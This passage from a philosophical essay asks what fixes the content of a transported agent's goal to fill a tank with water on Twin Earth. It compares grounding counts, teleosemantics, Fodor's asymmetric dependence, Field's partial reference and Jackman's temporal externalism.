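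A wholly fixed system also arrives with 10,000 groundings, acquired before it became fixed, but it stores no new ones, so the totals are the same on day 5,000 as on day 500. Discounting the old groundings makes no difference, because there are no new ones to outweigh them. The system still meets XYZ 20 times a day, but on Devitt's account these encounters should not count, because an encounter that leaves no trace cannot be part of the causal history of the ability that the system uses tomorrow. Anyone who counts them anyway will find that they equal the old groundings in number after 500 days for this system too.

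Counting the whole community's groundings changes the results again. A hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each with 10,000 groundings and adding 20 a day, has 10 million groundings and adds 20,000 a day. If the agent's word still belongs to a town like this on Earth, the agent's 20 encounters a day with XYZ will never catch up with the town's groundings in H2O. If the agent has joined such a town on Twin Earth, the natives' 10 million groundings in XYZ immediately outweigh the agent's 10,000 in H2O. If the whole town moved from Earth with the agent, its groundings in XYZ equal those in H2O after about 500 days, as they did for the agent alone.

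| Whose groundings count | Fixed program, growing memory: XYZ draws level or leads | Wholly fixed system: XYZ draws level or leads |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, all equal | After 500 days | Never |
| The agent's own, latest 1,000 only | After 25 days | Never |
| Those of a town left behind on Earth | Never | Never |
| Those of a town it joins on Twin Earth | On joining | On joining, if it can join |
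| Those of a town that moved with it | After about 500 days | After about 500 days |

Filling the tank with XYZ achieves the agent's goal only once XYZ has become the main source of groundings. In the last row, this change happens even to a wholly fixed system, because its neighbours supply the new groundings. This requires the system to remain part of their community without learning anything from them.

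Joining a new community is harder for the fixed system. Devitt holds that speakers take part in a convention because of an entry in their mental lexicon, and the system's entry for "water" comes from Earth. It can hear people on Twin Earth say "water" without borrowing the word from them. On his account, it would therefore keep its old goal even if everyone around it took it to be talking about XYZ.

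The exact dates are not believable. On day 501 the agent looks at the same lake and starts the same pump as on day 500, and it would be strange if another 20 encounters had turned a year and a half of failure into success. Devitt avoids such a sudden change by allowing a period of indeterminate reference, but a rule of this kind would still need exact dates for the start and end of that period.

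## Tracking, function and interpretation: other accounts of what fixes content

Counting groundings assumes that an encounter with a lake can make a concept refer to the liquid in it. Some philosophers have asked the more basic question of what makes any state of a brain or a machine about anything. Most want to answer it in terms of causes, probabilities or natural selection, because appealing to meanings or intentions would assume what they are trying to explain.

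To compare their answers, suppose that the agent with the tank has an inner signal, W, that comes on when it looks at its lake or tastes what comes out of the pipe. The agent also uses W to represent what belongs in the tank, so its goal is to have whatever W represents in the tank.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske began with the information that a signal carries. A car's fuel gauge tells the driver that there is fuel left only if the reading could not have occurred without any. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this definition, in which *k* stands for what the receiver already knows:

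*A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.*

Dretske's account of information rules out false information, so he explained false thoughts by the way people learn. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has responded. It still represents a bird, because that is the information it developed to carry, so the child has a false belief.

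On this account, W represents water if it developed during the agent's learning period to carry the information that water is present. The agent learned beside a lake on Earth, where W came on only in front of H2O. Dretske ignored possibilities that would disrupt the stable background against which a signal works. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring could, in some sense, start behaving like silly putty. If the possibility of XYZ setting off W is equally irrelevant on Earth, it doesn't lower the probability of H2O below 1, and W represents H2O. After the move, W responds to XYZ and misrepresents it as H2O, as the child misrepresents the aeroplane. The agent still wants H2O and is failing to get it.

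Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that learning has no principled end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and nothing marks when a wrong use stops being part of learning and becomes a mistake. Dretske allowed that a child's concept of water may be refined over time. So if the agent keeps learning on the new planet, its years there might count as further training, and W might come to represent XYZ.

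This objection is much weaker against a system that has stopped learning. If nothing inside the agent has changed since before the move, its learning ended before it met anything on the new planet, so nothing there could help fix what its states represent. We might still disagree about whether a wrong response before learning ended was a mistake or part of the learning, but that doesn't affect what happens after the move. The case of an agent with a fixed program and a growing memory is less clear. If it only stores new records, and W comes on in the same circumstances as before, it has arguably learned facts about the lake without relearning what W represents.

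Fodor had another objection, which applies equally to a fixed system. Suppose a student has finished learning to recognise dogs, then sees a fox and takes it for a dog. The student would have made the same response if the fox had appeared just before the training ended. The training therefore fits the hypothesis that the student learned to recognise dogs or foxes as well as the hypothesis that the student learned to recognise only dogs. Similarly, W would have come on if someone had shown the agent XYZ during training, so perhaps W has always represented either liquid.

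Dretske's own discussion of water makes this harder to answer. He asked why a child who learns to recognise water has not learned to recognise oxygen atoms, since all water contains them. He answered that the child would not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. But the agent would respond to XYZ, so the same test suggests that it never learned to recognise H2O in particular. Dretske could reply that there is rust on Earth and no XYZ, but he admitted that it is partly a pragmatic matter which possibilities we ignore. If engineers trained the agent, we could appeal to what they wanted it to detect, but that would leave the content of their own thoughts unexplained.

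Dretske later wrote of a state's function to indicate something, but noticed that it can be unclear what that something is. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards magnetic north, into the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. Have the magnets misrepresented where the mud is, or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. An agent that knows water only by its taste might then represent just the taste, which XYZ shares. A system that can no longer learn would fail this requirement, although Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988.

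### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In Fodor's own theory, what a signal represents depends on what would cause it, not on what actually happened to the thinker. Dogs and foxes can both set off someone's signal for dogs, but foxes do so only because people mistake them for dogs. The signal represents dogs because foxes wouldn't set it off if dogs no longer did, while dogs would still set it off if foxes no longer did.

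Applied to the agent, the theory is that W represents water if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that water causes W.
- Anything else that causes W does so only because water does, and water does not cause W only because the other thing does.
- This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between water and W would immediately break the other links.

The last condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but their salivation was not a thought about food.

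The theory has trouble with a thinker who cannot tell two liquids apart. If we changed the agent so that H2O no longer set off W, XYZ would no longer set it off either, because the agent recognises both by the same look and taste. The reverse is also true, so neither link is more basic than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that W then meets the conditions for representing neither H2O nor XYZ. It argues that a signal for jade fails too, because breaking the link with either of the two minerals called jade would break the link with jade.

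Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, concludes instead that Fodor's theory makes such a signal represent "H2O or XYZ". If so, either liquid would have satisfied the agent's goal from the start, the move did not change that goal, and the agent's duplicate on the new planet would share it. Aydede thinks we should perhaps welcome this result, but Fodor tried to avoid it.

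One of Fodor's replies was that the laws of nature rule out a liquid like XYZ, so we can ignore what it would cause. Preti (2000), in *Belief and Desire Under The Elms*, objects that Twin Earth raises a metaphysical problem about content, which does not depend on the laws of nature. Fodor also accepted that there could be pairs of different substances that seem alike, and gave jade as an example.

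In a footnote published in 1990, he suggested that what "water" means depends on whether the thinker could really come across the other liquid. If the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, "water" means only H2O. If XYZ is nearby and the thinker has missed it only by accident, the word covers both. This has strange consequences for the agent. Someone did take it to the new planet overnight, so XYZ was apparently within its reach all along, and its goal always covered both liquids. If the journey became possible only when someone built a fast enough rocket, the agent's goal widened on the day the rocket was ready, while the agent sat beside its lake on Earth. If the rocket is then destroyed, stranding the agent on the new planet, H2O is out of reach and the goal is for XYZ alone.

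Aydede adds that the suggestion conflicts with what Fodor said about unicorns. Nobody can reach a unicorn, but Fodor thought we can have a concept of one because of what unicorns would cause if they existed.

The theory works better for an agent that can tell the liquids apart with some effort. Suppose the agent has a test kit and would refuse XYZ after testing it. XYZ then sets off W only when the agent mistakes it for H2O, so W represents H2O, and the agent still wants H2O after the move. Storing new records makes no difference unless they change how the agent would respond. Slow switching would therefore require the agent's dispositions to change gradually, which might not happen even after forty years beside a new lake.

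### Millikan and selected function

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains this by what hearts did in the past. She writes that the definition of a function "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions". Roughly, an organ's function is something its ancestors did that helped the genes responsible for it to spread.

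Millikan applies this to signals by considering the system that uses them. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when the slap coincided with danger, so the slap represents danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. By the same reasoning, W represents water if the part of the agent that runs the pump succeeded in the past because W came on when water was there.

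David Papineau, a British philosopher who developed a similar theory, starts with desires. He holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect for which a past selection process, such as natural selection or learning from rewards, favoured it. Suppose that farmers on Earth tried many designs of agent and kept copying this one because it filled their tanks with H2O and their crops lived. Its goal is then to obtain H2O. Moving the agent doesn't change that history, so it goes on wanting H2O and failing to get it. An agent that learns from rewards could acquire a new goal if pumping XYZ proved rewarding, but a wholly fixed system could not acquire one in this way.

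Critics object that selection does not pick out a single description of what was selected. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Did selection favour detecting dogs, or detecting things that look like dogs? Millikan and Karen Neander answer that only dogs eat rabbits, so the rabbits survived by avoiding dogs. This answer helps less with XYZ, because XYZ would have watered the farmers' crops just as well. We can explain the agent's success by saying that it supplied H2O or that it supplied a liquid crops can use, and XYZ fits only the second description.

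Paul Pietroski makes a related point with imaginary creatures called kimu. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state that red produces in the kimu represents fewer snorf, although they might not recognise a snorf. W might similarly represent whatever keeps crops alive, in which case the agent achieves its goal on both planets.

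### Recent selection and unmodified copies

Functions can change. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm and become useful for flying only later. Because of such cases, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only recent selection determines a trait's function. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) quotes Godfrey-Smith's definition, on which a trait has the function of doing something only if it exists now partly because earlier instances did that thing and succeeded under selection "in the recent past".

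This allows copies of the agent to acquire a new goal without any change to their design. For example, a town on Twin Earth might install 50 unmodified copies of the agent and 50 machines of a rival design, which often let their tanks run dry. If the town replaces ten of the rivals with further copies each year, after five years it has 100 copies and no rivals. Each new copy matches the original as it was on Earth, but it is there because earlier copies filled the town's tanks with XYZ. Once the farmers' choices on Earth are no longer recent, the copies' function is to supply XYZ, and their goal is for XYZ.

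The rivals are essential to this story. Schwartz points out that selection requires variation, so it cannot favour a trait that every member of a population has. If the town had installed only copies of the agent, there would have been no selection, however useful the copies were. Even with the rivals, selection stops after the fifth year, and the new function could lapse once those five years are no longer recent.

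Schwartz suggests instead that for a trait to have a function, selection must have favoured it for doing something at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must have been useful recently for doing the same thing. The 100 copies meet both conditions for supplying XYZ, and continue to meet them after the rivals have gone. If there were never any rivals on Twin Earth, selection favoured the copies only for supplying H2O, but they now supply only XYZ. Oddly, they would then have lost their old function without gaining a new one, much as an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. On a theory that derives goals from functions, they might have no goal, unless we describe their function more broadly as supplying a liquid that people can use.

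Copying may not be necessary either. Justin Garson argues that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection, even if nothing reproduces. *Functions and Populations* (2024) defends a version of this view, on which a trait's function is an activity that caused it to persist or reproduce better than alternatives within a population. The members of the population must affect one another's chances, as machines do when they compete for limited places. If the town kept a single agent and scrapped its rivals, that agent could then acquire the function of supplying XYZ. This would apply even to a wholly fixed system, since the relevant changes are in which other machines survive.

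Selection changes a machine's function more slowly than the new owners' wishes changed that of Dennett's coin detector, since the machine must first outlast some competitors. But if the townspeople choose machines because they want XYZ, the agent's function still depends on what they want, and we would need to explain the content of *their* desires. Millikan and others avoid this problem for animals because natural selection doesn't involve desires.

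### Swampman

Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they make an organism's history affect the content of its present thoughts. Davidson's Swampman, a replica of Davidson that lightning produces by chance, could walk home and talk about philosophy without Davidson's friends noticing a difference. But no selection has shaped it and it has never learned anything, so according to Millikan's and Dretske's theories it has no beliefs or desires.

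Suppose lightning strikes beside the lake on Twin Earth and produces a replica of the agent. The replica finds the tank low and starts the pump, exactly as the moved agent does. According to those theories, the moved agent is trying to fill the tank with H2O, but the replica isn't trying to do anything.

Many people find this incredible. Fodor thought that Swampman shares Davidson's belief that water is wet because it shares his dispositions, and he counted this in favour of his own theory. Swampman might also have conscious experiences, if these depend only on the state of the brain. If Swampman has the experience of seeing something red, then presumably something seems red to it, and that looks like a state with content.

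Millikan and Neander reply that our reaction to the story is mistaken, as someone in 1700 would have been mistaken to think that there could be water without H2O. Having thoughts may depend on a hidden history, just as being water depends on a hidden structure. Papineau replies instead that his theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world, so he can accept that an imaginary creature might have thoughts of another kind. Critics doubt that he can say this and still claim to have explained what it is to have a thought.

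Others change the theory of function. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever would now contribute to the organism's fitness. This gives Swampman functions immediately, but the moved agent's content would also depend on what is useful in its new surroundings. If XYZ would keep the agent going there, W would presumably represent XYZ from the first morning. Nicholas Shea's theory allows a slower change, because it counts a system's own past survival as a source of functions. The replica could acquire a goal once its pumping had helped to keep it running, and the moved agent could acquire a goal for XYZ in the same way, without needing competitors or copies.

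### Interpretation

Davidson himself based content on interpretation rather than biological function. He thought that what people mean and believe is what a well-informed interpreter could work out from their behaviour and circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that in the most basic cases a word's meaning depends on the kinds of things that have caused the speaker to apply it. He also thought that a creature can have thoughts only if it interacts with another creature in a shared environment. On this view, W would represent water if water typically causes it and an interpreter who responds to the same lake could make sense of the agent by taking W to represent water.

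On Earth, the typical cause of W is H2O. On the first morning after the move, the cause is XYZ, but nearly all the earlier causes were H2O. The interpreter must decide how far back to look to say which cause is typical. Swampman has no history of such causes, which is presumably why Davidson denied that it had thoughts.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that fits best overall, giving them beliefs that their evidence supports and desires that make their actions reasonable. On his view, when several interpretations do this equally well, the correct one is the one that uses more natural categories, such as gold, rather than arbitrary groupings, such as gold before Tuesday and silver afterwards.

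An interpreter can't determine what the moved agent wants just by assuming that it acts reasonably. Running the pump is equally reasonable whether the agent wants H2O and believes the lake holds H2O, or wants XYZ and believes the lake holds XYZ. On the first reading, the agent's belief about the lake is false, but the mistake is understandable. The interpreter needs another criterion for choosing between the readings, and the obvious one is how many of the agent's beliefs each makes true.

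A simple scoring system, which neither Davidson nor Lewis proposed, shows how much the best interpretation depends on the weight given to old beliefs. Suppose the agent arrives with 1,000 beliefs about the water on Earth and then forms *m* beliefs about the new lake. An interpretation gets one point for each new belief it makes true and *w* points for each old one. Taking W to represent H2O scores 1,000*w*, and taking it to represent XYZ scores *m*. Taking it to represent both makes every belief true, but suppose this interpretation loses 200 points for combining two natural kinds. Its score is then 1,000*w* + *m* − 200, which is the highest only if 1,000*w* and *m* are both greater than 200.

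| Weight of each old belief (*w*) | After 50 new beliefs | After 150 new beliefs | After 1,000 new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2O | H2O | Both liquids |
| 0.1 | H2O | XYZ | XYZ |
| 0 | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

If old beliefs count as much as new ones, the agent's goal eventually widens to include XYZ but never excludes H2O. If old beliefs count for a tenth as much, XYZ replaces H2O after 100 new beliefs. If they count for nothing, the goal changes as soon as the agent forms its first belief about the lake. The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, so an interpreter cannot learn which weight is correct by observing it for longer. Heal suggests that the better interpretation may depend on our purposes. That would explain why observation cannot settle the question, but two interpreters with different purposes could then disagree about what the agent wants without either being wrong.

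A wholly fixed system keeps no record of its responses to the new lake, so an interpreter must decide whether to count those responses as beliefs. An interpreter who counts only stored beliefs will find the same 1,000 from Earth every day and conclude that the goal is still for H2O. One who separately tallies the system's daily responses and treats them as new beliefs will get the results in the table.

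## When nothing selects the old object or the new one

If two interpreters can disagree about what the agent wants without either being wrong, there may be no fact about whether its goal is for H2O or for XYZ. Even so, the goal would have content. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that a word can have no single definite referent and still appear in many true sentences. His example was the word "mass" as Newton and his followers used it.

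### Newton's "mass"

Newtonian physics had one quantity, mass, where Einstein's special theory of relativity has two. A body's proper mass is the same however fast the body moves, while its relativistic mass increases with its speed. If *m* is the proper mass, *v* the speed and *c* the speed of light, then:

*relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²)*

A body with a proper mass of 4 kilograms, moving at 60% of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms. At lower speeds the difference is tiny. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, which makes its relativistic mass greater than its proper mass by about five parts in a billion. Nobody in Newton's time could have detected so small a difference.

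Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on how fast it is moving. According to relativity, only the first principle is true of a moving body's relativistic mass, and only the second is true of its proper mass. So whichever quantity we take "mass" to have meant, Newtonians were right about one principle and wrong about the other.

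Both principles were central to their physics, and nothing in the way they used the word made one matter more than the other. It would therefore be arbitrary to say that they meant either proper mass or relativistic mass. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that Newton's terms and Einstein's referred to different things. *Meaning spaces* quotes him calling the usual derivation of Newton's laws from relativity, which considers only slow speeds, "spurious" because the resulting laws are not really Newton's. Field drew a less drastic conclusion. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the Newtonian word partially referred to both quantities. A word partially refers to several candidates when nothing selects one of them.

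To find out whether a sentence containing such a word is true, we read it once with each candidate.

- The sentence is true if it is true on every candidate.
- It is false if it is false on every candidate.
- It is neither true nor false if the candidates give different results.

"The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true, and "the Earth has more mass than the Sun" is false. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is neither true nor false. We have to use the same candidate throughout a sentence, so a sentence that asserts both Newtonian principles is false, because each candidate makes one of them false. Yet neither principle is false by itself. This seems a fair verdict on Newtonian physics, since physicists had to give up one of the principles but the meaning of "mass" did not determine which.

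### Two candidates for the tank

The same rule extends to goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to have at least 500 litres of water in a tank that holds 1,000, and nothing determines whether it means H2O or XYZ by "water". The tank satisfies the goal if it does so under both meanings, which requires at least 500 litres of each liquid. It fails the goal if it holds less than 500 litres of each. The table compares this goal with a broader one, to have at least 500 litres of liquid that is either H2O or XYZ. It assumes that the two liquids mix without reacting.

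| What the tank holds | If "water" means H2O | If "water" means XYZ | Indeterminate goal | Goal for either liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 litres of each | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 1,000 litres of XYZ | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Neither | Satisfied |
| 1,000 litres of H2O | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Neither | Satisfied |
| 300 litres of each | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
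| Nothing | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

An agent with the broader goal has succeeded as soon as it pumps 500 litres from the new lake, while an agent with the indeterminate goal has not definitely succeeded even with a full tank. The goals differ most clearly when the tank holds 300 litres of each liquid. That is enough for the broader goal, but too little H2O on one candidate and too little XYZ on the other.

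The wording of the goal matters too. If the agent wants the tank to hold nothing but water, any mixture fails, whichever candidate counts as water. The agent could then definitely fail by adding liquid, but never definitely succeed.

This indeterminacy is different from vagueness. "Keep the tank nearly full" is vague because no exact level marks where "nearly full" begins. But adding liquid to a tank in the doubtful range always brings it closer to clear success. Adding XYZ to a tank of XYZ never brings the agent closer to clearly meeting the indeterminate goal, which has two widely separated candidate objects and no series of slightly different ones between them. Some philosophers still use a rule like Field's for vague words, and call a vague sentence true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. A goal can also be both vague and indeterminate, if nothing settles which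 liquid it is for or exactly how much is enough.

Having an indeterminate goal is different from being uncertain about one's goal. An agent that is 70% confident that it wants H2O could be right or wrong, and more evidence might help it find out. If its goal is indeterminate, even someone who knew everything about its history, surroundings and inner workings would not find an answer. The agent might still feel no doubt, as Newton presumably felt none about what he meant by "mass".

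### What such a goal recommends

Sometimes the same action is best on both candidates. The agent should take 500 litres of each liquid if it can, and it should repair a leak whichever liquid is in the tank. When the candidates favour different actions, the rule doesn't determine which to choose. Suppose the agent now wants as much water as possible, and has to choose between a delivery of 800 litres of H2O and one of 1,000 litres of XYZ. The first is better if its goal is about H2O and the second is better if its goal is about XYZ, so neither is definitely better.

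The agent could give each candidate a weight and choose the larger total. With equal weights, the H2O counts for 400 litres and the XYZ for 500, so the agent should take the XYZ. If H2O has a weight of 0.6, the totals are 480 and 400, and it should take the H2O. For an uncertain agent, weights like these could express how likely it is to want each liquid. But here there is no fact about which liquid it wants, so the weights can't be probabilities, and partial reference does not by itself supply any other weights. Someone could base them on the share of the agent's experience that came from each liquid, but would need to explain why that share should guide its choices.

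If the agent treats either choice as permissible, it faces a different problem. Suppose it trades 1,000 litres of XYZ for 800 litres of H2O, then trades those for 900 litres of XYZ. Neither trade was definitely a mistake at the time, but together they leave the agent with 100 litres less XYZ and no more H2O. It can avoid this by refusing any trade that would leave it with less of one liquid and no more of the other than it had at some earlier time. An agent with a growing memory can follow that policy, but a wholly fixed system keeps no record of what it gave up, so it would need a cruder rule, such as never exchanging one liquid for another.

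Asking why the agent wanted water is often more useful than asking what "water" means. If the tank supplies a turbine that runs equally well on either liquid, the agent should take the larger delivery. If no further goal settles the choice, the agent may just have to decide. It will then have a definite goal from then on, but it is less clear whether the decision also settles what it wanted before.

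### The Druids and the aeroplane

In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson published a story about people whose word was open in a similar way. *Meaning in time* (Reinikainen, 2022) retells it. The Druids live on an isolated island where the only flying things are birds. When an aeroplane flies over, they cry out that there is a great silver bird in the sky, and from then on their word "bird" covers aeroplanes. But suppose the plane had crashed in a remote part of the island and they had found it months later. They would have called it a great silver house, and when they later saw other planes in the air, they would have concluded that some houses can fly.

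Before the plane came, "bird" may already have had a definite meaning on the island, which one group of Druids later got right and the other got wrong. Or the word may have been indeterminate, as Wilson thought, in something like Field's sense. A third possibility, which is a form of temporal externalism, is that its meaning depended on what the Druids went on to do.

In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) defends temporal externalism with a version of the story in which the word is "ave". Before any plane arrives, a Druid named Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. His other beliefs about aves favour *bird* and *flying thing* equally. If he first sees a plane in the air, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he decides that it is not an ave, and when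 it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. In both cases he thinks he has corrected a false belief and has always meant the same thing by "ave", and Jackman holds that he is right.

On Field's account, Edwin's early remark that some aves are tasty is true, because it is true whether "ave" means birds or flying things. His remark that all aves lay eggs is neither true nor false, because birds lay eggs but planes do not. Jackman would say that the remark about eggs was true if Edwin went on to use "ave" for birds, and false if he went on to use it for flying things.

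### How we describe what people used to say

Jackman's main evidence is how we ordinarily report past speech. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking type, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi River and gradually shade into each other, and classified them as races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lived across much of East Africa, and the name would have covered the whole species.

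Zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not. If someone wrote in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet, we would say the writer was right. If the explorers had taken the other route, people today would say the same writer was wrong. They would take the claim to be about the whole species, just as we take it to be about the zebras in Kenya.

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, gives a similar example about gold. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold, but very few of the samples were platinum. Large deposits turned up in South Africa in the 1920s, by which time chemists could tell the metals apart. If that platinum had come into circulation much earlier, people might have counted it as a second kind of gold, as they counted two minerals as jade. They would then have said that seventeenth-century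 speakers were talking about both metals. Putnam would call this an error, because the structure of the usual samples had already excluded platinum. Jackman thinks early usage may have left open whether "gold" included platinum.

He addresses his argument to people who already accept that a word's history and a community's usage help fix what a speaker means, and he does not take these reports to prove temporal externalism. If a practice of using a word extends into the past and includes other people, it seems arbitrary to say that it ends with the sentence someone is now speaking. Internalists have no reason to be persuaded, because they do not accept that history and community usage help fix meaning.

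On this view, later usage helps determine what earlier speakers meant only if it develops their usage. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, but our narrower use does not mean that people who called boys girls were mistaken. Jackman requires that the later meaning preserve enough of the earlier speakers' firmly held beliefs and habits, and that no rival meaning preserve significantly more. Both *bird* and *flying thing* pass this test for Edwin's "ave", but *fish* does not.

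A follower of Field can accept all the facts about how we report past speech and treat the reports as convenient simplifications, since it would be tedious to explain the history of zebra classification whenever we quoted a naturalist from 1820. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either account. His own account preserves more of what people say about themselves, since Edwin believes he has meant one definite thing all along.

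### Ball on disputes about definitions

Derek Ball (2024) defends temporal externalism in *Definition and dispute* by looking at arguments rather than reports. He argues that when people debate how to define something, their discussion helps to determine what their words meant all along and does not typically change the meaning.

Ball, in *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future*, illustrates the idea by altering Burge's story about arthritis. The patient now considers himself a medical expert. He thinks the ailment in his thigh is arthritis because it has the same cause as the ailments in people's joints and responds to the same treatment. He won't defer to other doctors, but he will listen to their reasons. If they persuade him, he will say he was silly to think he had arthritis in his thigh. If they fail, he may conclude that he and they were using the word differently. Ball thinks that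 either response could be correct, and that nothing about the patient when he first spoke need have determined which he would give. If so, what he meant at first depends partly on how the argument ends.

Ball also argues against partial reference, using an example from Field. Before Newton, people did not distinguish an object's weight from its mass, so nothing settled whether "heavier than" referred to weight or mass. Two people might argue about whether a feather on Earth is heavier than a barbell in space. One points out how easy the barbell would be to lift, the other how hard it would hit something, and one of them finally says "I was wrong". On Field's account, neither was definitely right, so Ball thinks the debate and the retraction would both be confused. He rejects the account because both seem sensible.

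This argument is too hasty. Two people can sensibly argue about which quantity "heavier than" should refer to, and the one with the weaker case can sensibly concede. That person's mistake might have been about the best way to use the phrase from now on.

An ordinary externalist can also explain why Ball's patient gives way. If the patient is willing to be guided by good reasons, perhaps he already meant whatever the best reasons would support. His later conversation with the doctors would then help him discover what he meant, not determine it. This explanation works well when the reasons favour one side. Ball therefore needs a dispute in which they favour neither, where it is less obvious that the person who gives way was mistaken from the start.

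### Should later usage count?

Many people find it incredible that what someone means today could depend on what others do next year. Jessica Brown objected in 2000 that we do not treat future usage as relevant to whether a current statement is true. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005) quotes her example of linguists in 1820 who have good evidence that people will later apply "Grant's zebra" more widely. The naturalists would expect the word to change its meaning, and would surely not take this as evidence against their claim about striped feet.

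Jackman replies that it depends on why the usage will change. "Zipper" began as a brand name and became a word for all such fasteners because people forgot its origin. Nobody had discovered anything about fasteners, so the change does not show what earlier speakers meant. But people stopped calling whales fish because they learned more about whales. If Jackman found out that biochemists would no longer call a certain substance a protein in three years, he would suspect that it was not a protein today. He thinks temporal externalism applies only when usage changes because people have good reasons to revise their beliefs.

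The distinction answers Brown's example, but it doesn't resolve the hardest part of the Druid case. Once Edwin knows about planes, he has a good reason to give up one of his two beliefs about aves, but no equally good reason to choose one over the other. Which he gives up depends on whether he first saw a plane in the air or on the ground. Jackman accepts this, and says that either revision would improve on what Edwin believed before. But then what Edwin is supposed to have meant is determined by the accident of where he first saw a plane, not by a discovery.

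This leads to the objection that what people meant in the past would depend on what happens later. Two groups of Druids could have the same history up to this morning and still have meant different things by "ave" for centuries. Jackman denies that this requires later events to cause earlier ones. If a woman's lottery number comes up on Friday, then she bought the winning ticket on Monday, although the draw had no effect on her purchase. He also distinguishes what is true from what is *settled*. Something is settled at a time if it holds in every future still possible then. If the future is open, it could have been true in 1820 that "Grant's zebra" meant the Kenyan race, even though this was not settled until later.

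The comparison with the lottery shows that the view is coherent. But the fact that a ticket wins does not explain why someone bought it, whereas goals are supposed to explain what people do. If Friday's events help to determine what the agent wanted on Tuesday, how could that desire explain why it started the pump on Tuesday? Jackman fairly answers that other kinds of externalism face the same difficulty, since the two Oscars have different desires and make the same movements. Still, the pump case adds to the worries of people who already question whether the Oscars' desires can explain their movements.

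Reinikainen asks what it would mean for later speakers to get their ancestors' meaning wrong. If whatever they decide is correct, there is no difference between being right and thinking they are right. Jackman's restriction helps, because the Druids would be wrong to decide that "ave" had always meant fish. But it doesn't help when they choose between *bird* and *flying thing*, because apparently either choice would be correct. Reinikainen suspects that defenders of the view have confused two claims. Later speakers may understand an earlier meaning better than the people who used the word, but it doesn't follow that different later events would have made that meaning different.

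A separate objection concerns Edwin's own mind. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* argues that his confidence that he has always understood "ave" in the same way must come from a stable, unconscious belief that guides him when he revises his other beliefs. This belief would have to leave a blank for future events to fill, which the paper argues it could not do. The belief that water is whatever liquid is in the lakes also leaves a blank, but the liquid that fills it is already there.

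This argument is not convincing as it stands. People can make plans for their first grandchild before they have one, and the plans are about whichever child arrives. Edwin may not need a special belief either. He may think his understanding has not changed just because he did not notice a change. The argument still raises the question of what connects him now to one particular course of later usage. Haukioja (2019), in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism*, looks for the connection in speakers' dispositions. Roughly, temporal externalism is true of a word if its user is disposed to reconsider earlier uses on learning how people will use it later. Reinikainen replies that giving someone this information might create the disposition instead of revealing it. The same doubt arose about what an agent would say on hearing that it had been moved.

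### A goal adopted before anything has settled it

Suppose that on Monday, on Earth, the agent adopts the goal of keeping water in the tank. It believes that water is whatever fills lakes and quenches thirst, and that all water has the same composition. On Earth these beliefs never conflict. That night someone moves the agent, and on Tuesday it fills the tank with XYZ.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent fills the tank from the lake automatically and examines the liquid only afterwards. Its next steps could resemble those of either group of Druids. It might use the lake for months, come to think of the liquid as an obvious case of water, and then read a chemical report and conclude that water comes in two kinds. Or it might read the report before using the lake again and conclude that the lake holds something else. According to temporal externalism, Monday's goal was for either liquid in the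 first case and for H2O alone in the second, so Tuesday's full tank would have been a success in the first case and a failure in the second.

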